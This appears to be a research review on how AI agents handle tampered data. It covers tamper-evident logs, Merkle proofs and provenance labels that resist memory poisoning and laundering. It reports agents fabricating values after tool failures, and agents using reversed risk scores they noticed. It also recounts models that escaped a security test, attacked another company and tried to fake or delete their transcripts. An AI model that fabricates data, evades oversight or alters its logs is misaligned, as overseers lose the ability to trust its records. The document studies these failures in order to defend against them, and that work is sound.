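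Kaynar and colleagues call the cause "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as soon as it receives it and builds on it. When a tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the query at most once in 91% of runs. The usual remedies did little for partial results. An instruction never to invent values cut fabrication from 17% to 14% overall, but left it at about 40% when the data was incomplete, presumably because the agent didn't realise that anything was missing. Adding a second model to supervise the agent and code to compare its answer with the tool outputs cut fabrication to 11% overall, but only to 32% on partial results. The comparison can't catch a total calculated from half the rows, because that total matches the rows the agent received.

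A tool's false report of success could mislead a model even when the data was obviously unusable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that could not answer the question, such as a bank balance that read "#Zx!!". They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value or a false excuse for not giving one. When the tool also reported an error, the model never answered dishonestly under the study's standard prompt. When the tool reported success, the rate of dishonest answers reached 45% for blacked-out values. Requiring the model to state first whether the retrieval had worked reduced the overall rate from 14% to under 1%. This is an easy and useful fix for broken tools, but it offers no obvious protection against a false account number, because the retrieval itself succeeds.

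Agents also make false claims when nobody has deliberately broken a tool. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), fewer than 2% of the claims made by each of four agents were false, but 37 to 41% of the memos contained at least one false claim because each memo makes many claims.

These studies graded answers and documents rather than entries in a company's database. But if the purchasing agent saves a wrong total as a supplier's yearly spending, it creates a false record as an authorised writer. The next agent to read that record will see an ordinary figure. A false statement saved in agent memory can mislead later sessions in the same way.

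### Noticing a false value and acting on it

An agent that notices a false value may still use it, as Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDrift*, a study of financial advice. They replayed conversations in which an agent recommended stocks to ten users over 23 steps. Each stock had a risk score *r* from 1 (safe) to 5 (speculative). In the altered sessions, the tool returned 6 − *r*, so Tesla's score of 5 became 1, and other figures and news headlines supported the false score.

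In 1,563 turns with altered data, none of the agents, which ran on seven models, openly questioned whether the data was reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the reversed scores in about 5 of its 230 turns but accepted the tool's figures anyway. The seven models recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the user in 65 to 93% of the altered turns, compared with 46 to 78% of turns with clean data. The clean-data rates were high partly because the agents had only ten stocks to choose from and a single unsuitable stock on a shortlist counted as a failure.

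When Wu and colleagues moved risk scores by no more than one point, the recommendations still changed 61% as much as they had under the full attack. A monitor that compared the scores with reference values caught every full reversal but missed all of these smaller shifts.

In *Sell Me This Stock*, the later version of the study, the researchers gave a leading model a cross-check based on its own knowledge of the stocks. The cross-check flagged the altered data in 99 to 100% of turns, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall. Asking the agent to verify its own work also failed, because the self-check read the same altered data.

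Wu and colleagues also examined a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, and found that its internal activity differed between reversed scores and randomly shuffled ones. They take this as a sign that the model distinguishes manipulated data but doesn't use the distinction when it makes a recommendation. The difference may not mean that the model recognises the data as false, since reversed scores are also more orderly than shuffled ones.

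It is therefore risky to paste a warning into the agent's context window and leave the decision to the agent. If a check finds that a supplier's account number has changed unexpectedly, software outside the agent should hold the payment until someone has confirmed the number through another channel. The agent then can't override the hold, even if it misinterprets the warning.

### Newer models and larger tables

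None of these experiments tested the most capable models available in late 2026, and their results are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted alterations better than the other two models in ToxicBench, but in the stock study it gave unsuitable recommendations more often than any of the other six. The tasks may explain the difference. In ToxicBench, a model could find the true data if it checked. The stock study offered no clean source, so a model that relied faithfully on its tools would be misled by them. Better models may well check more often, but checking won't give them the correct value when no available source contains it.

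Table size also matters. Most ToxicBench tables had 3 to 12 rows, so an agent could reread the whole table in a single query. Spotting 50 altered entries among 10,000 is much harder, particularly for an agent that looks up one supplier at a time and never sees the rest.

The experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms, because they mostly measured what agents do with bad data. An agent told to be suspicious might also question correct records, and because so few suppliers in the table had altered records, most of its warnings would be wrong even at a 1% false-positive rate.

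## How can hashes and logs prove that a record was changed?

Ordinary software can reliably detect that a value has changed, which the agents in these experiments seldom did. It compares the record with a fingerprint taken before the change, so it doesn't need to judge whether an account number looks right. This works as long as the intruder couldn't also alter the fingerprint.

### A fingerprint for each record

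Suppose the company hashes each of its 10,000 supplier records on the first of the month and stores the hashes in an extra column of the table. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, each hash is 32 bytes, so the column takes up 320 kilobytes. At the end of the month, a program hashes every record again and compares the results with the column. If the intruder edited 50 records but didn't change the column, the program finds all 50.

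An intruder who knows about the column will update it. The company can prevent that with a message authentication code (MAC), a kind of hash that nobody can compute without a secret key. But the purchasing software needs the key whenever it saves a legitimate change, so an intruder who takes over that software has the key too. Even without the key, an intruder can delete a record together with its fingerprint, or restore last year's record with last year's fingerprint, and every remaining pair will still match.

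The program also has to hash exactly the same characters each time. "1200" and "1200.00" are the same price but have unrelated hashes. If two systems record the same event in different formats, a later hash mismatch could come from the formatting or from an edit. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, therefore treats a fixed format as a security requirement.

Most changes to a supplier table are legitimate. If staff update 200 other records during the month, the comparison flags 250 records, of which 50 are bad, so its positive predictive value is 20%. To identify the 200 legitimate changes, the company needs a log of the changes it meant to make that the intruder can't rewrite.

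### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, wrote the rule as

C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ X_i)

where X_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and C_i is the running hash after that entry.

For example, a toy hash function might multiply the previous running hash by 31, add the new entry and keep the last three digits. Suppose the log holds three successive approved prices for the same part, and the running hash starts at 0.

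| Entry | Approved price | Running hash in the log | Running hash if the first price becomes 432 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 432 |
| 2 | 415 | 187 | 807 |
| 3 | 420 | 217 | 437 |

If someone changes only the first price, to 432, a verifier who recalculates the chain gets 432 where the log has 412. If the intruder also corrects the first hash, the mismatch moves to the second entry, because 31 × 432 + 415 ends in 807, not 187. To hide the edit, the intruder has to replace every later hash, including the latest one.

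A real hash function must also prevent the intruder from cancelling out the change with a second one. With the toy version, changing the second price to 795 would bring the running hash back to 187, but nobody knows how to find such a change for SHA-256.

However, someone with full access to the log can change a price and recalculate every later hash. A computer can do this for a chain of 10,000 entries in well under a second, and the resulting chain is valid despite the false price. The intruder could also delete the last few entries, since a shorter chain is valid too. Only someone who had recorded the original final hash, 217, elsewhere would discover that it no longer matches.

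A copy of the latest hash kept outside the system is an external anchor. The company could email the hash to its accountants every evening, and if anyone later rewrote that day's entries, the new hash wouldn't match the emailed one. Entries made since the last email would still be unprotected. The anchor also has to be out of the intruder's reach. A second database under the same administrators may stop an outsider who has broken into only one database, but it doesn't stop the administrators, who can change both.

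### Protecting entries from before a break-in

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, tackled this problem for devices that only occasionally contact a trusted computer, such as an electronic wallet that sometimes connects to a bank terminal. The device and the trusted computer start with a shared secret key. For each new entry, the device does the following:

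1. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a MAC of the running hash, and stores this with the entry.
3. It replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old key.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who takes over just after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and can't produce valid MACs for the first 500. The trusted computer still has the original key, so it can work out all the later ones and check every entry. The intruder can delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements, so the trusted computer will notice the gap when it next receives the log. This protection is called forward integrity.

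Forward integrity doesn't protect entries written after the break-in, because by then the intruder has the current key. The thieves at Bangladesh Bank were inside its systems before they sent the forged payment orders, so forward integrity would not have protected the log entries about those orders. Sending each entry to another computer immediately would have been better. Schneier and Kelsey recommend their method only for computers without a connection reliable enough to do that, and most company servers have one.

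### Merkle trees

To confirm one old entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, a verifier has to work through everything in between. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach put this at 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. With a Merkle tree, their prototype needed about 3 kilobytes.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with four records. The software hashes each record, giving h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes the first two results together to get h12 and the other two to get h34. Finally it hashes h12 and h34 together to get a single top hash, the root. A change to record 3 alters h3, then h34, then the root.

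An inclusion proof lets someone who knows the root check record 3 without seeing the other records. The log's operator supplies record 3 and two hashes, h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the record, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the final hash with the root. To pass off a false record, an intruder would have to find hashes that lead from it to the same root, which is infeasible with a collision-resistant hash function.

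Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Thirteen levels cover 8,192 records and fourteen cover 16,384, so a proof for one of 10,000 suppliers needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured the same size in PunkGo, an open-source system that logs what AI agents do on a personal computer. Producing the proof took about 19 milliseconds because the software first loaded every hash in the tree. In another test, Zhang logged five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The inclusion proof for that action correctly failed.

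The company's payment software could check such a proof before every payment. It would get the supplier record and the 14 hashes from the database, but take the current root from somewhere the intruder can't write to. Last year's record would fail the check, because it belongs to an earlier version of the table with a different root. This works only if the tree covers the current table. In a log, old entries stay in place and their proofs remain valid, so an inclusion proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest.

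These proofs also cover only stored records. A total calculated on request, like some of those altered in ToxicBench, has no fingerprint.

The agent may also need to know whether an answer leaves something out. To make this possible, Crosby and Wallach store a summary at each branch of the tree. If each summary gives the highest payment beneath that branch, and the hashes cover the summaries, an auditor can ask for all payments above $50,000 and check that every branch missing from the answer has a maximum of $50,000 or less. If the summaries give the lowest price instead, the agent can detect a server that left out the cheapest offer for copper pipe. The company has to choose the summaries when it sets up the log, so it must know in advance which questions it will want to ask.

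### Proving that a log has only grown

The root changes whenever the log gains an entry, so a verifier who kept yesterday's root needs a way to check that today's log still begins with the same entries. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. Today's root is the hash of two smaller roots joined together, one for each half of the log, and the first of these is yesterday's root. The operator only needs to supply the second, which the verifier joins to yesterday's root and hashes. If the result matches today's root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the number grows as slowly as it does for inclusion proofs.

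Crosby and Wallach call their version of this structure a history tree. Their prototype logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when signing was done elsewhere.

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine is honest until someone breaks into it. Crosby and Wallach allow for an operator who is dishonest from the start. The proofs help against such an operator only if someone asks for them. An operator who knows that nobody will ever check a particular root can falsify everything beneath it. The operator could also show different customers two different versions of the log, with valid proofs for each. To catch this, customers have to pass the roots they receive to auditors who compare them, and at least one auditor must be honest.

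Certificate Transparency uses this approach and now protects billions of web certificates, according to Zhang. A browser relies on a certificate to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website, for example, so an attacker with a fraudulent certificate could impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs that support both kinds of proof. A fraudulent certificate can still get into a log, but the bank can search the logs for certificates in its name and find any it didn't order. Similarly, a company could let each supplier look up the bank details the company holds for that supplier, since the supplier knows the right account number.

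Ledger databases apply these methods to ordinary tables. They keep earlier versions of each row, add every change to an append-only log, and produce hashes of that log that can be anchored elsewhere. An auditor can replay the logged changes and check that they produce the current table. If an intruder has edited the stored files directly, the table will not match the replayed result.

This replay takes a lot of computing for a large database. Google's design for public logs and tables of this kind separates the checks that every user should run from full audits, which require the entire dataset. Google expects only a small number of dedicated auditors to carry out full audits. A table of 10,000 suppliers, however, is small enough to replay every night.

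### Logs for AI agents

Few AI agents have any of this protection. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most of them write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and a second model check its verdicts. They found no record designed to be tamper-evident in 13 of the frameworks. The other three had an append-only log, but the software that ran the agent also wrote it.

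The agents themselves are sometimes the intruders. Brömme recounts that in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts of what the agents had done. An agent's log should therefore be kept somewhere the agent can't freely write to.

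*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the log on a separate machine. The agent sends each tool call to a gateway there, which checks who asked for the action and whether they have permission, then records its decision in a hash chain. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash, a sequence number and a standardised version of the entry. A verification program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break, distinguishing a gap in the numbering from a broken link or an altered entry. If the company has to delete personal data, the software erases the encrypted contents but keeps the hashes, so the program can still verify the rest of the chain.

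The gateway took 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds per decision, including the permission check and database writes, while the models took at least a second to respond. PunkGo needed about 1.3 milliseconds to log a change, mostly because of storage. Either delay is negligible for an agent that places orders. aiAuthZ supplies its latest hash but leaves the operator to anchor it. Without anchoring, as Kodathala acknowledges, someone with full control of the audit database could rewrite the entire database undetected.

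In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) designed a recorder that chains events together, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of 100, and anchors the batch by publishing a 32-byte hash on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. Each batch's hash also covers the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a gap. To test the system, they tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. The table shows how often they detected each change as they added parts of the system.

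| Change to the log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and external anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork (a second, internally valid version) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% figures arose because one of the ten test positions was the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against, so they don't mean that a chain misses a tenth of all edits. In the first three rows, the intruder changed entries without rebuilding the hashes. An intruder with full access would build something like the fork, which only the anchor detected. None of the checks raised a false alarm, as expected with exact comparisons.

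Recording an event took about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The blockchain fees depend on how often the recorder publishes. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that publishing in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to alter an event before the anchor protected it. Batches of 10 would shorten this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

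Most companies don't need a blockchain. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it is useful in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral third party. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough. A published hash can't restore lost data, so if an intruder destroys the only copy of the log, the hash proves only that the log existed.

### False and missing entries

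Like signatures, all of these methods protect an entry only after it reaches the log, so they would preserve the account number from the forged letter. PunkGo has the same limit by design. When an agent reports the result of a command, PunkGo checks the report's format and records it, but doesn't check whether it is true.

A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was falsified before it was hashed. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, an AI coding agent. They gave aider's harness (the software around the model that calls tools and writes the log) a hash chain over its own log, then made it write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness falsified each entry before hashing it. A separate log, kept by a process outside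 the harness, exposed all 28 falsehoods.

The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, SWE-agent's log was missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although it looked complete each time.

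### Why signatures can't prove completeness

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites this experiment and makes a general argument. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every external email its agent sent. The agent may have sent only emails A and B, both with approval, or it may also have sent email C without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of the cases, so the auditor can only conclude that the log doesn't show whether the claim is true.

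Signatures, hash chains and external anchors can't reveal that email C was left out, because the company applies them only to the entries it submits. The signatures and hashes on those entries are the same whether or not email C was sent, so everything verifies. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that the company's agent team doesn't control and that would have shown email C, such as the log of a mail server that handles all outgoing messages.

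Disproving the claim takes less evidence than proving it. One email from the agent with no matching entry in a complete, independent list of approvals is enough, no matter how many other records are missing.

Even a clear discrepancy can be hard to interpret. In one of Zhao's invented examples, the agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail server shows four. The agent may have hidden one, or a person may have used the same account.

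Zhao's argument assumes that the independent record is accurate and beyond the company's control. That record may also be incomplete if some emails never pass through the mail server. Kodathala ran into this problem when testing the gateway with two agent programs. When the agent kept its built-in tools, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's log would have passed verification even though the action was missing from it. Kodathala's remedies are to block every other network route out of the agent's machine and to keep passwords on the gateway, so a tool that bypasses it can't log in to anything.

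Specialised hardware could make the logging software harder to replace undetected. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's own log to an aircraft crew's logbook, and proposes adding the equivalent of a sealed flight recorder. A secure component in the computer would measure the software that writes the log, and an independent party would check the measurement. This check would expose replaced software, but the genuine software could still record a false account number.

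### How well does an independent log work?

Dai and colleagues place their outside log at two points that a harness can't avoid. One part records everything that passes between the harness and the model, and the other records the programs that the harness starts and the files that change. Software then compares the log with the agent's own record. Anything found only in the log was omitted from the agent's record, and anything found only in the agent's record was added or altered.

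For the strictest test, they fixed all the rules before creating any records, then ran three coding agents with a model from another company. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or altered text flagged none of the 84 sound records, while the check for omissions flagged 15, all because calls really were missing from SWE-agent's records.

AI models that read the agents' records without the outside log did much worse. On a different set of runs, two of three models caught 49% of the alterations. The third caught 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the sound records.

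The checks raised no false alarms in 84 records, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. At that rate, if 50 of 10,000 records were false, only about one alarm in eight would be genuine. In an earlier test, the checks flagged 37 of 115 sound records under the exceptions the researchers had chosen in advance. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause: harnesses don't send the last tool output of a run back to the model. A company that adopts this method should expect to spend some time finding such exceptions for its own software.

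An attacker can also look for gaps in the rules. Dai and colleagues gave a model the full rules and asked it to add false passages to the records. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. After a one-line correction, it failed in all 50 attempts of the next round, but the stricter check also flagged 2 of 21 sound records from one agent.

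A harness that also deceives the model is harder to catch. In 14 runs, the researchers changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before the model or the agent's record received it. The model traffic and the agent's record therefore both showed the false result. But the outside log also held the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the test had really failed.

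The company itself might rewrite the outside log. If the model's provider keeps its own copies of the exchanges, they can be used to check the log, because the company doesn't control them. For the 84 runs of the strictest test, the provider had kept copies of all 708 exchanges, and these matched the outside log exactly.

The bank already keeps an independent record of the purchasing agent's payments. Comparing that record with the agent's log would expose a payment missing from the log, or a log entry for a payment that never took place. It would not expose a payment to the fraudster's account that appears correctly in both.

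## Can provenance tracking show which records to trust?

Hashes can't reveal that an account number came from a forged letter. To find that out, someone has to check the number's provenance.

### The history of one account number

The usual vocabulary for provenance comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. Its three basic terms are entity, activity and agent. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a letter or a database row. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. Agents in this sense include clerks, companies and ordinary programs as well as AI agents.

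Links connect the three. For one supplier's account number, the graph looks like this:

1. The supplier fills in a form with its bank details. The form is an entity, and the supplier is responsible for it.
2. A clerk types in the number. This activity uses the form and generates a row in the database, so the row derives from the form. The clerk acts on behalf of the company.
3. The purchasing agent reads the row and saves a short summary of the supplier in its memory. The summary is a new entity that derives from the row.
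4. An invoice arrives and the purchasing agent pays it. The payment is an activity that uses the invoice and the summary.

Anyone who doubts the payment can follow the links back from the summary to the row, the form and the supplier. Engineers call this chain the data's lineage.

An intruder who writes a new number directly into the database leaves a row that no clerk's entry generated. If all 50 edits were made this way, a program that lists rows with no link to a clerk's entry will find all 50. Other edits leave a link that looks odd. The clerk's entry may have used no form, or a form two years older than the change. A maintenance program that normally only tidies the database may have generated a new account number. The number on the form may also differ from the one in the row, which a program will detect only if it compares the contents as well as the links.

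Harmless gaps produce false alarms. Suppose the company imported 300 of its records from an older system and never linked them to forms. The list then has 350 rows, and only one in seven is bad. Staff could check the 300 once and add the missing links. A gap would then be much stronger evidence of tampering.

The links vary in quality. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance in AI agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds: links the software records as it runs, links a person or model infers afterwards, and links the agent declares itself. They consider the last kind the weakest. For example, the purchasing agent may be wrong when it writes "source: supplier form" in its note. Even a recorded link can be ambiguous. W3C points out that an artist may mix a paint that never reaches the canvas, so a painting doesn't derive from everything the artist used.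 Similarly, the purchasing agent may read 20 supplier rows before it writes a note about one of them. The log can show that it read all 20, but finding out which ones affected the note takes further work, such as rerunning the agent without one of them.

An intruder who can write to the provenance store can add a false link, so the links need the same hash chains and external anchors as any other log.

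### What agent memory systems record

In practice, the chain often breaks at the third step, where the agent writes a summary. Wang and colleagues rated seven well-known memory systems, including MemGPT and Mem0. All seven at least partly supported tracing what they write and retrieve, but none fully supported handling contradictory entries or checking an entry against the evidence behind it. Four exposed information that could reveal a contradiction but had no mechanism to use it. The designers mostly aimed for good recall, personalisation and efficiency.

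A useful memory entry would include its source, the time of writing, the agent that wrote it, the evidence for it, and any later revisions. It would also show whether the text is a direct observation, an extracted fact, or the agent's inference. Without these details, later checks are limited to the entry's wording.

Security tools that watch an agent from outside did better on contradictions and evidence, but they track only what influences the agent during a single run. Their findings don't persist after the session ends, although a poisoned memory does. The descriptions of the surveyed logging systems also didn't mention any protection against later changes to the logs.

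None of the survey's 25 benchmark entries tests provenance from the original evidence through tools and memory to recovery, so it is hard to tell how well any product would perform over that whole chain. Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether a memory entry can be traced to its source. Wang and colleagues found the survey's 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points and had no independent second rater, so they may have missed some systems.

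### Labels that travel with the data

A full graph suits an investigator with time to read it, but an agent about to pay an invoice needs a quicker answer, such as a label that marks the account number as trusted or untrusted. The underlying method is information-flow control, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work on it from 1976. *Flowsh* (2026) describes the version for AI agents, in which software labels each input, passes the labels on as the agent uses the data, and checks every tool call against a policy before it runs.

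With two labels, a result is trusted if every input is trusted, and untrusted otherwise. If the purchasing agent adds up nine prices from signed contracts and one from an anonymous web page, the total is untrusted.

One problem is that the untrusted label spreads. Once a single web page enters the context window, everything the model produces afterwards is untrusted, and a strict policy would stop it from paying anyone. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system designed to limit this. FIDES stores untrusted tool results outside the window and shows the model only a placeholder, which the model can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the model needs information from the contents, a second model with no access to tools can read them and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. With suitable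 policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of tests for prompt injection.

FIDES's labels belong to a single run of an agent, whereas a memory may stay in use for months. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, apply the same rule to saved memories. For a claim *q* in a memory, they require

authority(*q*) ≤ the lowest authority of any source that supports *q*.

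The labels have six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Reading data requires only the external level, but a purchase requires user-confirmed. Suppose a note combines a supplier's address, which the user confirmed, with an account number from a web page. The address keeps its user-confirmed level and the account number stays external, so the agent can't use the note to make a payment. The labels are stored in fields that the model can't edit, and writing "the user confirmed this" in the note doesn't change them. Only a recorded confirmation for that user, target and type of action can raise the level.

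Applying the rule to each claim separately matters. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, also tried giving every memory the lowest label of any source in the conversation. The agents then took only 5% of the actions they should have refused, but also only 5% of those they should have taken.

### How an untrusted statement gains a trusted label

Provenance labels fail if an untrusted statement can acquire a more trusted label, which researchers call laundering. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways this can happen. The agent may summarise an untrusted page in its own words, so the summary looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may repeat untrusted text, as when a company's internal search returns an email from a stranger. An attacker may also plant the same false account number in several documents,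 which then seem to confirm one another.

The first route needs no attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) mentions a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex who reported that a summary had recorded the assistant's own plan as something the user had authorised. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, with a casual remark that a colleague called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both products stored it as a plain fact every time, while a control system that kept the original wording never did. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role in a session that the memory never recorded. An agent then wrongly granted 69% of all requests when it used mem0 and 75% when it used LangMem.

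To measure how often this happens, Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came only from a source that shouldn't authorise the later action. They tested seven models, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system saved some unauthorised claims without the limits that came with their source. The remaining combination saved no unauthorised claims. On average, the systems omitted 74% of these claims, saved 8% with their limits and saved 18% without them, so about two thirds of the saved claims had lost their limits.

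Zhan and colleagues then gave agents memories with the source removed. The agents took the requested action in 50.3% of cases where they should have refused and 49.4% where they should have gone ahead, so they could not usefully tell the two apart. Describing the source in the text of the memory reduced the rate of wrong actions only to 40.5%. A separate, explicit label reduced it to 5.8%, while the rate of right actions rose slightly to 53.9%.

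Kwon found that ordinary descriptions of a source have little effect because models respond mainly to how confident a statement sounds. With one exception, five models granted access at the same rate whether a false claim about Alice stood alone, came from "a user", or came from a forged "system of record". Wording such as "rumor has it" stopped nearly all of these grants, but an attacker can avoid such wording.

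Signatures don't help with a laundered note either, because the agent really did write it. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, therefore combine signatures with a record of each entry's parents, the earlier entries that influenced it. Every entry has a risk number from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry *c* takes the highest number among its important parents:

risk(*c*) = max { risk(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ* }

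Here *w* is a weight from 0 to 1 that estimates how strongly parent *p* influenced *c*, and *τ* is a cut-off. If a note depends on a clerk's entry with risk 0 and a web page with risk 3, and both weights exceed *τ*, the note gets a risk of 3.

The estimate may weaken each time the agent rewrites its notes. In one of Ouyang and Hou's test schedules, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before. The fourth link has a weight of about 0.31 and the fifth about 0.22, so a cut-off of 0.3 misses the link at the fifth rewriting. An entry with no parent above the cut-off counts as trusted, and Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker who pushes the estimates down could exploit this. They note that a company can reverse the default, but that doing so causes more false alarms.

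### Fixing the origin when the entry is written

Louck proposes assigning authority to each entry when it is written. A monitor outside the model labels the entry by the channel it came through, and no later change to the text can improve the label. Content from the user or a trusted tool may trigger an action. The agent's own notes may only inform an answer, and external content can do neither on its own authority. A note or tool output that draws on untrusted material inherits the untrusted label, which blocks the first two laundering routes.

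An untrusted value becomes usable only if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's registry and the bank, confirm it, or if the user approves the specific action. The approval works once and covers one payee and one amount, so an attacker can't reuse it for another payment. Planted copies don't count as independent sources, so an attacker can't get a false value confirmed by planting it in several places.

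For the guarantee to hold, the monitor must identify the true channel of every entry, and the channels must be authenticated. The attacker may control external content but must not be able to forge an origin label, break the cryptography or approve actions as the user.

Louck used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps in a small model of a system. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. The program established three results:

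- If the decision depends on an entry's content, or on a history that the attacker can alter through that content, an attack exists. In the example it found, untrusted text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it.
- If the monitor doesn't fix the origin at writing time, an attack also exists.
- If it does fix the origin and enforces the rules for confirmation, none of the model's 3,270 reachable states contains a successful attack.

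A record's content is an unreliable basis for trust because a paraphrase can look harmless while keeping a false value. Its history is also unreliable if the paraphrase breaks the link to the source, or if the last link leads to a trusted tool that merely repeated what it received. Treating records with unclear histories as untrusted solves only part of the problem. When Louck tested this stricter policy, the success rate of laundering a false value through a summary fell from 78% to 0%, but laundering through a trusted tool still worked 74% of the time. The policy also blocked every legitimate action whose history was unclear.

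The program also checked that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions, but a complete machine-checked proof for systems of any size doesn't exist yet.

In experiments with eight language models, 84% of direct attacks and 68% of laundering attempts succeeded when there was no defence. A defence based on content stopped the direct attacks but none of the laundering attempts. One based on history cut the success rate of laundering to 47%. Louck's method stopped both kinds of attack and still allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation.

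These zeros follow largely from the design, because the simulated attacks arrived through channels that the monitor labelled correctly. Louck also reimplemented the rival defences, so the comparison may be unfair to the original products. For example, Ouyang and Hou's simplest setting links a new note to everything the agent had retrieved, which should also preserve the link to the sources when the agent writes a summary. Software should record what information the agent had available when it wrote a note, instead of inferring this later from the finished text.

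When Louck dropped the assumption that trusted sources are honest, one compromised source could not get a payment through, but two independent ones succeeded in 67% of attempts. Requiring three confirmations stopped the two sources. Two compromised sources that shared a supplier of data also succeeded in 67% of attempts, until the monitor counted them as one source. A company would therefore need to know where its confirming sources get their information.

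Records can mislead even when every origin is correct. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* points out that the software may replay, reorder or omit genuine statements by the user. If a manager approves a payment and then cancels it, a record containing only the approval is misleading, even though the manager wrote it. The paper's remedy is to give the authorisation check all of the user's messages in order.

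### What the checks cost

A legitimate supplier may well send its new account number by email, and a system that treats everything from outside as untrusted will delay that number along with the false ones. To measure this effect, Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, ran six models through 60 simulated sessions of office work, such as paying invoices and sending reports, and gave each model 150 planted items over five repetitions. Motwani compared no defence, labels that the model could see but could ignore, and the same labels enforced by software.

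The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. It also gives the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, measured in separate runs with no attacker.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Completed alone: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
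| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
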